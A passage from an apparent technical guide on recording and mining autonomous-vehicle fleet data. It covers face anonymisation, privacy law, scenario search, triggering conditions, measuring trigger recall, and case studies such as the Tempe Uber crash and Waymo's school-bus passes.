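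Buettner and colleagues counted a face or plate as protected if their method covered at least 80% of its labelled box. On PP4AV, a public set of 3,203 driving images, the method protected 97.8% of faces and 95.5% of plates. The best competitor, UrbanAnonymizer, protected 82.1% and 87.9%. Of the 80 faces the method missed, 58 had an estimated size below 8 pixels, which the software is designed to leave unblurred as too small to recognise. The software also added about two face blurs per image in places where the dataset had no labelled face, and each of these could hide a detail that an engineer needs.

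Even at a detection rate of 99%, a fleet would expose many people:

50,000 clips × 10 people × 1% = 5,000 unblurred people a month.

At 97.8%, the number rises to 11,000. Both figures assume that the rate applies to each person, but Buettner and colleagues measured it on single images. Someone who is in view for 100 frames is exposed if the software misses them in even one. If misses at 99% were independent from frame to frame, 63% of such people would be exposed. Real misses tend to affect the same person repeatedly, so the true share is between 1% and 63%. Tracking people from frame to frame would help, because the software could blur a head in frames where it missed it but had found it just before and just after.

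The misses probably won't be spread evenly either, because the blurring software is also a learned component. It can miss the same unusual people as the car's detector, whose failures the recorder is meant to capture. Adding a prompt that searched directly for faces reduced the number of faces the software missed on PP4AV from 601 to 80. Many of the 601 belonged to people who were heavily obscured.

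Processing takes about 3 seconds per image on one high-end graphics card. The example fleet's clips contain 330 million camera frames a month, so blurring them all would take about 380 such cards running continuously. A car couldn't run the method on board, because one camera records 90 frames in those 3 seconds. The developer could use a faster, less accurate detector in the car and then apply this method when the clips arrive.

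Hiding a person's face doesn't make them anonymous. *MIRAGE* (2026), a paper on privacy for people filmed by smart glasses, points out that recognition systems can also use clothing, body shape, posture and gait. It warns that tests against a fixed recogniser can greatly understate the risk, because an attacker can retrain the recogniser on anonymised images. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports tests that tried to match original full-body pictures of people with anonymised ones. The top match was correct for 62.4% of pictures before anonymisation, 16.9% after the people were replaced with synthetic ones, and 9.4% after blurring, which severely damaged the images.

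### Synthetic faces

Replacing a face with a generated one can preserve the direction a pedestrian is looking. Buettner and colleagues start from the blurred head and guide an image generator with the estimated head position and facial keypoints, such as the eyes and nose. To measure the effect, they ran a pretrained pose model on the original and altered images and checked how closely its results on the altered images matched those on the originals. The scores below are for PP4AV.

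| Measure | Blurred | Synthetic face |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision for body keypoints (out of 100) | 39.9 | 68.3 |
| Average precision for head keypoints (out of 100) | 11.7 | 54.2 |
| Typical error in head direction | 9.9° | 4.4° |
| Faces matched to the correct original | 3.3% | 6.4% |

The synthetic faces were more useful but also easier to match to the originals. The trade-off was more extreme in Buettner and colleagues' reproduction of an older generator, LDFA. Keypoint precision stayed at 89.7, but an attacker with the originals could match 78.5% of the faces. Generating faces also adds about 4 seconds per image, which would raise the number of graphics cards the example fleet needs to about 890.

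### Training on anonymised images

Whether anonymisation harms a detector depends mostly on how much of the person it changes. In *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023) trained models on anonymised images and tested them on originals. The table gives the models' average precision for people, out of 100.

| Dataset and task | People with a detected face | Original | Faces blurred | Whole bodies blurred | Whole bodies synthetic |
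|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (driving), outlining people | 25% | 35.0 | 34.9 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| BDD100K (driving), outlining people | 7% | 32.0 | 31.7 | 0.5 | 12.8 |
| COCO (everyday photos), locating body keypoints | 64% | 65.2 | 53.5 | 4.4 | 15.6 |

Blurring faces hardly affected the models on the two driving datasets, partly because the software found few faces to blur. Over 90% of the people in BDD100K were left unchanged as a result. COCO contains more and larger faces, and precision there fell by 11.7 points. Hukkelås and Lindseth suspect that the model learned to associate blur with people, which doesn't help on unblurred test images. Using synthetic faces instead reduced the drop to 4.6 points.

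A more recent test is consistent with the driving results. *R-LiViT* (2025), which presents a dataset from roadside sensors, compared detectors trained on original and anonymised images. With anonymised images, average precision for detecting people changed from 37.65 to 37.55 for Faster R-CNN, from 34.59 to 34.67 for YOLOv8, and from 31.88 to 31.29 for RT-DETR. None of these differences is significant.

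However, some studies have found that anonymising images can make recognition less accurate. Chen, Eberhardinger and Maucher (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval*, review a 2022 study in which blurring faces and number plates in Cityscapes significantly reduced the accuracy of labelling pixels that show people, but had little effect on vehicles. They also describe a 2024 study in which objects that often appear with people (a carried mattress would be one) became harder to recognise when the people were anonymised.

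Anonymising people in the recordings is most likely to harm tasks that depend on faces or posture, such as finding keypoints, estimating where someone is looking and recognising actions. A developer who wants to predict whether a pedestrian has noticed the car has a much better reason to keep faces unaltered than one who only needs to detect the pedestrian.

### Features, gradients and federated learning

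A fleet can also avoid uploading images, for instance by sending only feature vectors. This leaves engineers with nothing to view or label, and it doesn't completely hide people. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2016), Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox trained a network to turn an image classifier's features back into pictures. The network recovered colours and rough outlines even from the classifier's deepest layers. An attacker who only wants to recognise someone may not need a picture, because two vectors from the same person can be very similar.

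In federated learning, the images stay in the car. The server sends out a model, each car trains it briefly on its own data and returns the changes to the weights, and the server averages them. These changes come from gradients, which describe how the model's error varies with each weight. Gradients can reveal the training data. Suppose the first layer computes w · x + b from an input x. Then

gradient for w = δ × x and gradient for b = δ,

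where δ depends on the error. Anyone who has both gradients can divide the first by the second and recover x exactly, as long as δ isn't zero.

This shortcut works for a single input to a simple layer. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han attacked more complex networks by starting with random noise and adjusting it until it produced the same gradients as the real data. They reconstructed small images almost pixel for pixel from batches of up to eight. Larger batches, higher resolutions and several training steps between uploads make the attack harder, as does secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of many cars' changes.

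Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on what a result can reveal about any one car. For any set of possible results S,

P(result in S with the car's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S without them),

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, one car's participation can make a result at most about 11% more likely.

Differential privacy works well for counts. If each car reports at most once a month whether it met a canopied scooter, the server can achieve ε = 1 by adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 to the total. A total of 50 would still be informative, and nobody could reliably tell whether a particular car had contributed to it.

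Training is harder to protect without losing rare events. The server limits each car's change to the model to a maximum length C and adds noise with a standard deviation of, say, C in every direction. (This kind of noise gives a slightly weaker guarantee than the formula above.) The combined signal from 50 cars that met the same condition could be up to 50 times the typical noise, but the signal from a single car would be no larger than the noise. The method therefore hides whatever is unique to one car, including a novel condition that only that car has met. The guarantee also applies to each car rather than each person filmed, so it is much weaker for a pedestrian who appears in the data of 40 cars.

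Federated learning has a more basic drawback in the mattress case. The car needs a correct label to learn from the scene, but its detector misclassified the person as a traffic sign, and no engineer sees the images to correct the mistake. These methods can help measure and learn known conditions without collecting everyone's images, but somebody still has to look at some clips to discover a new one.

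### What the law requires

Under European law, a connected car counts as terminal equipment, like a phone. According to the European Data Protection Board, a company generally needs the user's prior consent to store or read data on it, unless the storage or access is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. Collecting clips to train the next detector would probably not qualify for this exception. Any further use of personal data also needs a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation.

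Developers can't ask every pedestrian for consent. For development drives, the DSK therefore considers "legitimate interest" the usual legal basis, which requires the developer to weigh its interest against the rights of the people filmed. The developer's case is stronger because the system classifies pedestrians without identifying them and may make roads safer. Filming people outside traffic, such as guests on a restaurant terrace, weakens the case. So does filming the same street repeatedly, unless the developer documented beforehand why another recording was necessary, for example because it was expected to produce important new findings.

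The developer must also carry out a data protection impact assessment, mark the car with a camera symbol and the purpose of the recording, and publish the details on a website. Volkswagen accepted a fine of 1.1 million euros over a camera-equipped test car that Austrian police stopped in 2019. According to Orrick's *EU Enforcement Update* (2022), the authority found four violations, one concerning the signs with a camera symbol. The DSK's paper covers specially equipped and marked test vehicles, so a company that records with its customers' private cars can't rely on it directly.

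People have the right to ask whether a car filmed them, but a developer that has made its location data less precise may be unable to answer, even if they give the exact place, day and time. The GDPR doesn't require the developer to identify people solely to handle such requests, but the developer must be able to show that it can't identify them.

The rules also differ between countries. In *Response to your Inquiry Regarding the Data Protection Assessment* (2025), a letter about dashcams and in-car cameras, EDPB chair Anu Talus wrote that national requirements make full consistency harder to achieve. She advised organisations to assess their role and the risks case by case.

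The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products access to the data generated by their use and lets them share it with others. A manufacturer may use the non-personal part of this data only under a contract with the user. The Act doesn't override the GDPR, so if a car's owner requests a clip that shows a pedestrian, the manufacturer needs a valid legal basis for handing over the pedestrian's data.

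China's provisions on automotive data security, in force since October 2021, are stricter about what leaves the car and favour processing data inside it. A company that collects data about people outside the car for driving safety, without their consent, must anonymise the data before sending it out of the car, for instance by deleting frames that identify someone or obscuring faces. Footage from outside the car that contains faces or number plates also counts as "important data", which companies must store in China and can export only after a security assessment. A fleet operating there therefore needs a blurring method fast enough to run on board, even if it misses more faces.

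### The dispute over unblurred images

Manufacturers told the DSK that they can't anonymise images from development drives, because blurring or blacking out faces and number plates would increase the risk that a system fails to recognise real traffic situations. The data protection authority of Lower Saxony has taken a similar view. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, the authority's guidance is that pixelated images would not train such systems properly. Just Auto reports another industry argument, that manufacturers can't identify the pedestrians their cameras film.

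The DSK recognises the interest in safer systems, but says developers must check regularly whether anonymisation, synthetic data or a closed test track would be enough, even if none of them is enough today, and document the result. The argument that pedestrians are unidentifiable is also weak, because a stored face, a number plate or an exact time and place can allow others to identify them even if the manufacturer has no wish to.

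Most of the experiments on driving data found that blurring faces caused little or no loss in detector performance, which supports blurring by default in recordings used to train detectors. The experiments don't support it for estimating where pedestrians are looking. They also leave open whether to blur recordings used to investigate a failure, because blurring, like compression, can change what a detector finds.

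Before deleting an original recording, an engineer can put the blurred copy through the same check as a compressed clip. If the old detector's outputs on the copy match those the car stored, the copy is probably good enough for most later work, and she can delete the original. If they differ, she has a documented reason to keep the original under restricted access until the investigation ends.

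## Searching recorded drives for rare scenarios and their causes

The example fleet's 50,000 clips a month add up to about 278 hours of driving. Watching the front camera alone would keep two people busy full time, so engineers use software to narrow the archive before anyone watches it. (All figures for the fleet in this section are illustrative.)

### From the archive to a named condition

Engineers start the search by filtering out duplicate clips. One event can produce several clips if it sets off two triggers or if ten cars pass the same sofa beside the road. Engineers merge overlapping clips from the same car, then look for near-copies among the rest. They hide the copies from reviewers but keep the clips' records to estimate how common a condition is.

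Removing clips because they look nearly identical to others can discard the ones an engineer wants. *A Graph-Based Metric on Dataset Diversity and Redundancy Evaluation* (He, Chen and colleagues) reports a case in which a common method removed frames that looked alike but differed in meaning. The method keeps a small set of frames chosen so that every other frame resembles one of them. It could easily treat a street at dusk with a mattress crossing it as a copy of the same street without one.

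He and colleagues instead have a vision-language model (one that takes in both images and text) describe each frame using a vocabulary of over 350 attributes. One of their measures of overlap is

similarity = attributes in both frames ÷ attributes in either frame.

If two frames share nine attributes and one of them also shows a large carried object, their similarity is still 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9. The engineer should therefore keep any clip with an attribute that is rare in the archive, however similar the clip is to others. GPT-4o needed about 46 seconds to describe each frame, so describing one frame from each of the fleet's clips would take over 600 hours if the model processed them one at a time.

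Next, a neural network turns the remaining clips into feature vectors, and a clustering method groups similar ones. Small clusters and isolated clips are worth reviewing early. In *Towards Explainable, Safe Autonomous Driving with Language Embeddings for Novelty Identification*, Greer and Trivedi (2024) clustered scenes using vectors from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. They report that this isolated novel scenes in two real datasets, one from a vehicle and one from roadside cameras. They also generated text explaining how a novel scene differed from the others, but evaluated these explanations only through examples. Before reviewing a cluster, the engineer should check that its clips weren't grouped just because they came from one camera version, the problem that distorted the V-JEPA 2 novelty score.

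Clustering needs no query, but an engineer who already suspects a particular condition can search for it directly. She can apply a rule to stored signals, such as hard braking with no detected person, or type a description. The software ranks the results, and reviewers watch the top ones and label those that match. They then name the condition and define it clearly enough for a colleague to apply the definition to a new clip. "Pedestrian mostly hidden by a carried object" is more useful than "mattress" because it also covers wardrobes and large paintings.

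### How text search works

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network that produce vectors of the same length. During training, it receives batches of N images with their captions. Training raises the similarity of the N correct pairs and lowers that of the N² − N wrong ones. The similarity of an image vector u and a text vector v is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|).

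The software searches the archive by converting the engineer's text into a vector and ranking the stored images by their similarity to it. One image a second from each of the 11 cameras gives 11 million vectors a month. Each vector has 512 four-byte numbers, so a month's vectors take up about 23 gigabytes and fit in one server's memory. This lets the engineer try a dozen phrasings in a few minutes. She doesn't need example clips, and the search can find people whom the car's detector missed.

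CLIP is weak at finding small objects. Suppose a camera with a 60-degree view produces images 2,000 pixels wide. At 30 metres, the shins below the mattress are about 23 pixels high. Common versions of CLIP shrink the image to 224 pixels across, which leaves the shins less than 3 pixels high. The engineer can search enlarged crops instead, but a crop may cut out whatever makes the scene unusual.

Relations between objects also cause errors. "A car behind a bicycle" and "a bicycle behind a car" use the same words and describe similar images, so their vectors can be almost the same. Timing is even harder, because a single image can't show whether the car braked before or after a pedestrian stepped out.

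NVIDIA's *AV Causal Scenario Retrieval Challenge* tests video searches based on spatial, temporal and causal relationships, using about 2,000 text queries and more than 600 videos. Its main measure is R-Precision. If R videos match a query, R-Precision is the share of them that appear in the first R results. NVIDIA plans to release the final results on 29 November 2026.

### Searching object tracks

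A track records one object's type, size and position from frame to frame, so it contains the timing and geometry that a single image vector lacks. *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2026) compares searching tracks with searching image vectors, using 10,000 descriptions of scenarios in the Argoverse 2 driving dataset. For each description, a method must decide whether the scenario occurs in a recording, when, and which objects are involved.

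Their own method has a language model translate the description into a short program. The program combines ready-made functions such as "turning", "accelerating" and "heading toward", and picks out the tracks that satisfy them. The main score, HOTA-Temporal, is based on

√(detection accuracy × association accuracy),

averaged over stricter and looser requirements for an object's position. Association accuracy measures how well a method follows the same object over time. Only the moments when the description holds count as correct.

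| Method on the 2025 task | HOTA-Temporal (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| CLIP similarity between the text and a crop of each object | 17.2 |
| All objects of the type mentioned | 19.2 |
| GPT-5, given the tracks and map | 37.2 |
| Generated program | 50.1 |
| Winning competition entry | 53.4 |
| Generated program with human-labelled tracks | 64.8 |

CLIP did worse than a baseline that selects every car whenever the description mentions a car. Davidson and colleagues attribute its poor results to the crops, which show neither the surrounding objects nor what happens before and after. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well CLIP searches whole images. Judging by the last row, better tracks would probably help a great deal, but many errors would remain even with correct tracks.

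Some of those errors arise when a language model translates a description into a program. For "car following a bicyclist", the model wrote a program that also accepted a car and a bicycle travelling in opposite directions. Language models also often swapped the two objects in a relation. Programs failed on weather and lighting because no function covered them. In an earlier version of the paper, Davidson, Ramanan and Peri (2025) considered the approach too slow for real-world use because it runs both a large tracking model and the generated programs.

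The 2026 competition was harder, so its lower scores don't mean that the methods have become worse. According to the *RefAV* project page, the organisers increased the number of visual events from 120 to 600 and gave every description both matching and non-matching cases. The program-based baseline scored 26.27 and the best entry 38.50, according to the leaderboard reproduced in *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (Deng, Xue and colleagues, 2026).

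*AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that came third, with a score of 36.38, by combining tracks with visual checks. A vision-language model uses the images to answer questions that can't be answered from tracks, such as whether the road is wet, whether something hides an object, or whether a person is carrying something. The system also runs each generated program on real recordings, summarises the results and has the language model correct obvious mistakes. For example, a program that finds nothing may have limits that are too strict.

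On the validation data, the score started at 22.14. Repairing broken tracks raised it to 24.04, and better track functions plus the visual checks raised it to 31.46. Correcting programs after a trial run brought it to 33.96. Rewording the query without changing its meaning, such as keeping "stopped" distinct from "parked", added one more point.

This design suits the mattress scene better than CLIP or tracks alone. The visual checks cover occlusion and carried objects, and the track repair also works backwards in time. If the tracker recognises the person only at the kerb, the repair may extend the track back to the crossing. But if the tracker never finds the person, there is no track to check.

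Deng and colleagues use a vision-language model as a final filter, discarding a result if the model doesn't detect the described event. Their system scored 27.91, only slightly above the baseline. Such a filter is risky in a search for novel conditions because the model may reject scenes it doesn't recognise.

Even the best methods would leave the fleet's reviewers with a lot to watch. The competition also scores methods on balanced accuracy for whole recordings, which averages the share of matching recordings found and the share of non-matching ones rejected. The highest value on the leaderboard was 80.75%. If both shares were 80%, a search for the 40 clips of hidden pedestrians would return 32 of them along with about 10,000 others. Reviewers would need 56 hours to watch these results, one-fifth of the time needed to watch every clip.

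### How Waymo searched 6.4 million miles

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger search by the robotaxi company Waymo for difficult scenes to test end-to-end driving models. The researchers sorted driving logs into 11 categories, including construction, cyclists, cut-ins, special vehicles and foreign object debris.

Most categories had specific criteria. The pedestrian criteria included someone crossing while partly hidden and someone whose unexpected behaviour required an emergency response. The debris category covered animals, furniture and flooded roads. The rules used automatic labels for objects, their tracks, their predicted movements and the map. The team used the language model Gemini to search for particular unusual objects for the "Spotlight" category.

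To measure how selective the process was, Xu and colleagues applied it to a recent set of logs.

| Step | Miles remaining | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Driving logs searched | 6,391,012 | 100% |
| After automated selection | 6,888 | 0.1% |
| After human review, which kept 30% | About 2,070 | 0.03% |

The published dataset contains 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each, with 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. Xu and colleagues give the total as about 12 hours, but 4,021 20-second clips add up to 22 hours.

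The paper says the scenes occur with a frequency of less than 0.03%. This is the share of miles that passed both filters, so it doesn't measure how often any one event occurs, such as furniture falling onto the road. The calculation also counts every scene that the automated selection missed as ordinary driving.

Xu and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how rare each scene looked, from 0 to 100. The rarest tenth of their test scenes averaged about 93, and their dataset scored higher than the other datasets they compared it with. Because Gemini also helped choose some of the scenes, the comparison isn't fully independent.

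The review after mining is worth copying because it gives engineers a starting point for finding the cause of a failure. Labellers watched the whole clip, then marked the earliest frame in which the critical event was visible and wrote down why they chose that frame.

### From a clip to a triggering condition

Some datasets also label causes. NVIDIA's *Physical AI AV Reasoning Challenge* (2026) gives each mined scenario a "chain-of-causation" that describes the relevant road users, their interactions and how the car should behave. An explanation written from one clip is only a hypothesis, because the clip doesn't record what would have happened under other conditions.

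The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but whose specification or performance is inadequate for the situation. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is revising the standard, and the revision was at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

*Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report from the automotive standards body ASAM, defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a driving scenario that sets off a system reaction and may lead to a hazardous event. This differs from an on-board trigger, which makes a recorder save a clip. Low sun, for example, can be a triggering condition even if no recorder reacts to it.

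The current edition of the standard, published by ISO (2022), divides scenarios into four areas. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the car follows a painted lorry at midday | Area 2: the car brakes for a reflection, and engineers know about it |
| Unknown | Area 4: the first canopied scooter appears, and the detector handles it correctly | Area 3: the car brakes for a reflection, and nobody knows about it |

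Finding an unsafe condition moves it from Area 3 (unknown and unsafe) to Area 2 (known and unsafe), and a successful fix moves it to Area 1 (known and safe). According to ASAM, the safety argument depends on showing that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to encounter further unknown, unsafe ones. Searching recordings helps with the second part, but only if engineers can turn what they find into conditions they can recognise and test.

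### Investigating a false braking event

Suppose a car in the fleet brakes hard on a clear road, 30 metres behind a milk tanker, because its detector has reported an oncoming vehicle that doesn't exist. The low sun behind the car, the wet road or the tanker's polished steel back could have caused the error.

The engineer searches two months of clips for hard braking combined with a reported oncoming vehicle that isn't in the images, and finds 20 events. All 20 involve low sun and a polished tanker, and 12 involve a wet road. Wet roads make up about 15% of the fleet's driving but 60% of these failures, which suggests but doesn't prove that reflections from the road surface are to blame.

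But the failures could share this feature without the wet road causing any of them. Milk tankers often collect from farms at dawn, when the sun is low and the road may still be wet from dew or overnight rain. The recorder's triggers can create similar patterns because they over-represent low sun on wet roads. Clustering also groups images that look alike, so every cluster has shared features whether or not they matter.

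To tell these explanations apart, the engineer needs clips with the same conditions but without the failure. The hard-braking trigger can't provide them, so she sends the fleet a small classifier that recognises polished tankers and saves a clip whether or not the car brakes. The next month, the fleet returns 500 clips.

| Sun | Road | Clips behind a polished tanker | False braking events |
|---|---|---|---|
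| Low and behind the car | Wet | 60 | 6 |
| Low and behind the car | Dry | 40 | 4 |
| Any other position, or hidden | Wet | 80 | 0 |
| Any other position, or hidden | Dry | 320 | 0 |

In low sun, the car braked in 10% of encounters with tankers, whether the road was wet or dry. Wet roads make up 60% of all these encounters, the same share as among the original failures. The road surface therefore no longer looks like a likely cause, though the counts are too small to rule out a moderate effect, with 95% intervals of about 4% to 20% for wet roads and 3% to 24% for dry ones. She also finds 300 archived clips of painted lorries in the same low sun, none of which shows false braking.

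This comparison is much better evidence than the original cluster, but another difference could still explain the result, such as drivers following tankers more closely at dawn. She can quickly test the reflection's effect by replaying a raw clip with the bright reflection on the tank painted out. If the detector no longer reports the oncoming vehicle, but still reports it when she paints out an equally large patch of road instead, the reflection is probably responsible. The edit itself could affect the detector, so she also hires a tanker and tests the car on a closed track.

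She starts with all three suspected causes present and changes one at a time, keeping speed and distance the same.

| Change | False braking events in 40 runs |
|---|---|
| None: low sun behind the car, wet road, polished tank | 12 |
| Dry road | 11 |
| Matt film over the polished steel | 0 |
| High sun | 0 |

Removing the reflection or the low sun prevents the failure, while drying the road makes almost no difference. She alternates runs with and without the film during the same hour so that the changing light doesn't distort the comparison. The test doesn't cover every combination, so she can't tell, for example, whether a wet road matters when the sun is high. Testing all eight combinations of the three factors would take 320 runs instead of 160.

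She can now write down the triggering condition: the car follows a vehicle with a polished, curved metal rear at 15 to 40 metres, while the sun is less than 12 degrees above the horizon and roughly behind the car. The distance and sun angles come from the clips in which the failure occurred, so the true limits may be wider. The entry also includes the affected software versions and the car's reaction, hard braking for a non-existent oncoming vehicle.

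For the estimated scope, she records about 100 encounters and 10 false braking events in 50,000 hours of driving. Both numbers may be too low, because the classifier can miss tankers. How many false braking events are acceptable is a separate decision. ISO (2019), the predecessor of the current standard, gives an example of how to define an acceptable false-alarm rate for automatic emergency braking.

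She also lists untested cases, such as polished buses and headlights reflected at night. If a later clip shows the car braking behind a chrome-plated coach, the next engineer can check whether it belongs to the same condition before starting a new investigation.

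## Checking what the recorder missed

If the tanker classifier missed as many encounters as the 100 it found, the engineer's archive would look exactly the same, because a missed encounter leaves no clip. To measure trigger recall, the share of true occurrences that the triggers capture, she needs examples that she didn't find through the triggers. She can stage them, take them from fully labelled drives, look for them in random clips, or collect reports from outside the company. (All figures for the example fleet in this section are illustrative.)

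### Finding occurrences without the triggers

A colleague stages the mattress scene by carrying a mattress across a closed street in front of fleet cars 50 times, and the engineer counts how many crossings reach the archive. If 40 do, the estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. Staging tests every step through to the archive, so it also reveals a full storage drive or a failed upload. But the result applies only to scenes like the staged ones. Drivers who expect the mattress may also brake early and gently, so a hard-braking trigger could fire less often than it would in traffic.

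Replay uses test vehicles that record whole drives. Annotators mark every occurrence of a condition, and the engineer can run every version of a trigger on the same recordings. However, the fleet meets a hidden pedestrian only once per 1,000 hours, so she would need about 50,000 hours of labelled driving to get 50 examples. Replay is more practical for common conditions, such as pedestrians partly hidden by parked cars. It can also miss faults that occur only in service, for instance when an overloaded on-board computer skips a trigger's check.

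The fleet's 2,000 random clips a month add up to 11 hours. Reviewers look for anything that should have fired a trigger, then check whether one did. Suppose the detector misses a nearby pedestrian in 20 of the clips, and a trigger fired in 8 of those 20. The triggers' estimated recall for such errors is then 40%, with an interval of about 22% to 61%. Random clips represent ordinary driving better than staged scenes do, but they will almost never include rare situations such as a person behind a mattress.

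Outside reports can come from drivers, police, insurers or other people's cameras. The engineer looks for a clip that matches the time and place of each report. This is harder if the developer has replaced exact positions with districts to protect privacy.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and checking what share of a later catch has marks. This method, called capture–recapture, also works with two lists of events. Suppose that over two months the triggers find 60 hidden pedestrians, outside reports describe 20, and 12 are on both lists. If the triggers are as likely to capture a reported occurrence as an unreported one, then

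trigger recall = 12 ÷ 20 = 60%

total occurrences = 60 × 20 ÷ 12 = 100.

The lists contain 68 different occurrences, so about 32 are on neither. With only 20 reports, the estimate is rough. The 95% interval for recall runs from about 39% to 78%, which puts the total between about 77 and 155. Matching errors also distort the estimate. If two witnesses give the wrong street and the engineer fails to match their reports to the recordings, the overlap drops to 10 and the estimated total rises to 120.

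The estimate can also be badly wrong if both routes are more likely to catch conspicuous events. A person who steps out in front of a car is likely to cause both hard braking and a complaint, while one who crosses well ahead of it may cause neither. The table shows how the same counts could arise from 176 occurrences.

| Type of occurrence | True number | Found by triggers | Reported from outside | On both lists |
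|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 48 | 44 | 12 | 11 |
| Inconspicuous | 128 | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 176 | 60 | 20 | 12 |

The engineer would still calculate a total of 100 and a recall of 60%, but the true recall is 34%. If she can sort the events by type, she can estimate the total for each type separately. This gives 44 × 12 ÷ 11 = 48 and 16 × 8 ÷ 1 = 128. Both totals are correct, but the estimate for inconspicuous events depends on a single match, and one more match would halve it to 64.

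The error goes the other way if the two routes tend to pick up different events, as they might if pedestrians complain mainly about cars that didn't brake. The overlap would then be too small and the estimated total too high. Most triggers and most witnesses respond to dramatic events, so 60% is more likely to be too high than too low, and any rate the engineer calculates from it is likely to be too low. Neither list will include the person standing still at the kerb if no trigger fires and nobody notices the detector's error.

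### Tempe: model outputs that the video didn't show

Serious incidents allow a more detailed check because investigators compare several sources. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that she becomes visible on the forward-facing video only about two seconds before impact. Someone who saw only the video might conclude that the car detected her too late.

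The logged model outputs show that the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was over 100 metres away.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
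| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Every time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it kept treating her as stationary or as travelling along the road while she walked across it. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design didn't allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When it finally detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added out of concern about false alarms. An engineer with only the video might have collected more night-time images of pedestrians, which would not have fixed the loss of earlier positions or the braking delay.

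A trigger that counted how often the system changed its classification of an object could have flagged this problem in earlier, harmless encounters. Uber's test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. In June 2018, the city counted 66 pedestrians in a day along the stretch of road where the crash happened, though a nearby musical event probably raised the number. Uber's cars may therefore have encountered people crossing there before the crash.

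The recordings also let Volvo, which built the car, simulate how its own emergency braking would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. That system was switched off during automated driving. In the simulation, which assumed ideal sensors, it avoided the collision in 17 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The Tempe case shows that a recorder needs to log every classification and predicted path with a timestamp, including those the software later replaces.

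### Austin: a pattern found by cameras on school buses

In September 2025, an Atlanta television station aired video of a driverless Waymo car going around a stopped school bus. The regulator NHTSA opened an investigation in October, according to Michigan Public (2025). The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review video from its own bus cameras, which film vehicles that pass while the stop arm is out. As FOX 7 Austin reported in *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district found 20 illegal passes by Waymo cars since August. Its bus drivers had not reported any of them. The count later rose to 23, according to Education Week (2026).

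Waymo said it had found a software issue that could make its cars slow or stop for a school bus and then keep going. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company updated the software on 17 November and believed its cars now performed better than human drivers in such situations. This explanation doesn't show whether Waymo's own triggers flagged the passes before the district did. A driverless car can roll slowly past a bus without braking hard, handing over control or hitting anything, so many ordinary triggers would not fire.

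The bus cameras provided an independent check on the update. They recorded further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, as FOX 7 Austin reported in *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. School Transportation News reports that the district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all vehicles, but a fair comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers would also need the number of times each group encountered a stopped bus.

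The January incident shows why the car's own records are still necessary. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reports that the car stopped and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. An investigator with only the bus video could see the car stop and leave but would not learn about the wrong answer. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause when it published this account in March 2026.

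Waymo could measure its trigger recall by checking whether a trigger had saved each pass on the district's list. To investigate the passes that the triggers missed, it would need other records from the same drives. The district discovered passes from August only after the Atlanta video aired in September, so records kept for only a week would already have been deleted. A recorder should therefore keep a compact log of every drive, including messages to and from remote assistants, until outside reports have had time to arrive.

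### Jeju Air 2216: recorders that stopped too early

A recorder can also fail during the event itself. In December 2024, Jeju Air Flight 2216 crashed at Muan International Airport in South Korea, killing 179 people. The transport ministry disclosed that both flight recorders had stopped about four minutes before the crash, according to AFP's *Black boxes on crashed Jeju Air flight that killed 179 stopped recording* (2025).

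The control tower warned the crew about birds at 08:57:50, the recorders stopped one minute later, and the aircraft hit an embankment at 09:02:57, according to Good Morning America's account of the investigators' preliminary report. Investigators found feathers and bird blood on both engines. AVweb's *Last Four Minutes Of CVR, FDR Data Missing From Jeju Crash* describes a complete loss of electrical power as a prominent but unproven theory for the missing data. Investigators said they had other sources of data and were confident they would find the cause of the crash.

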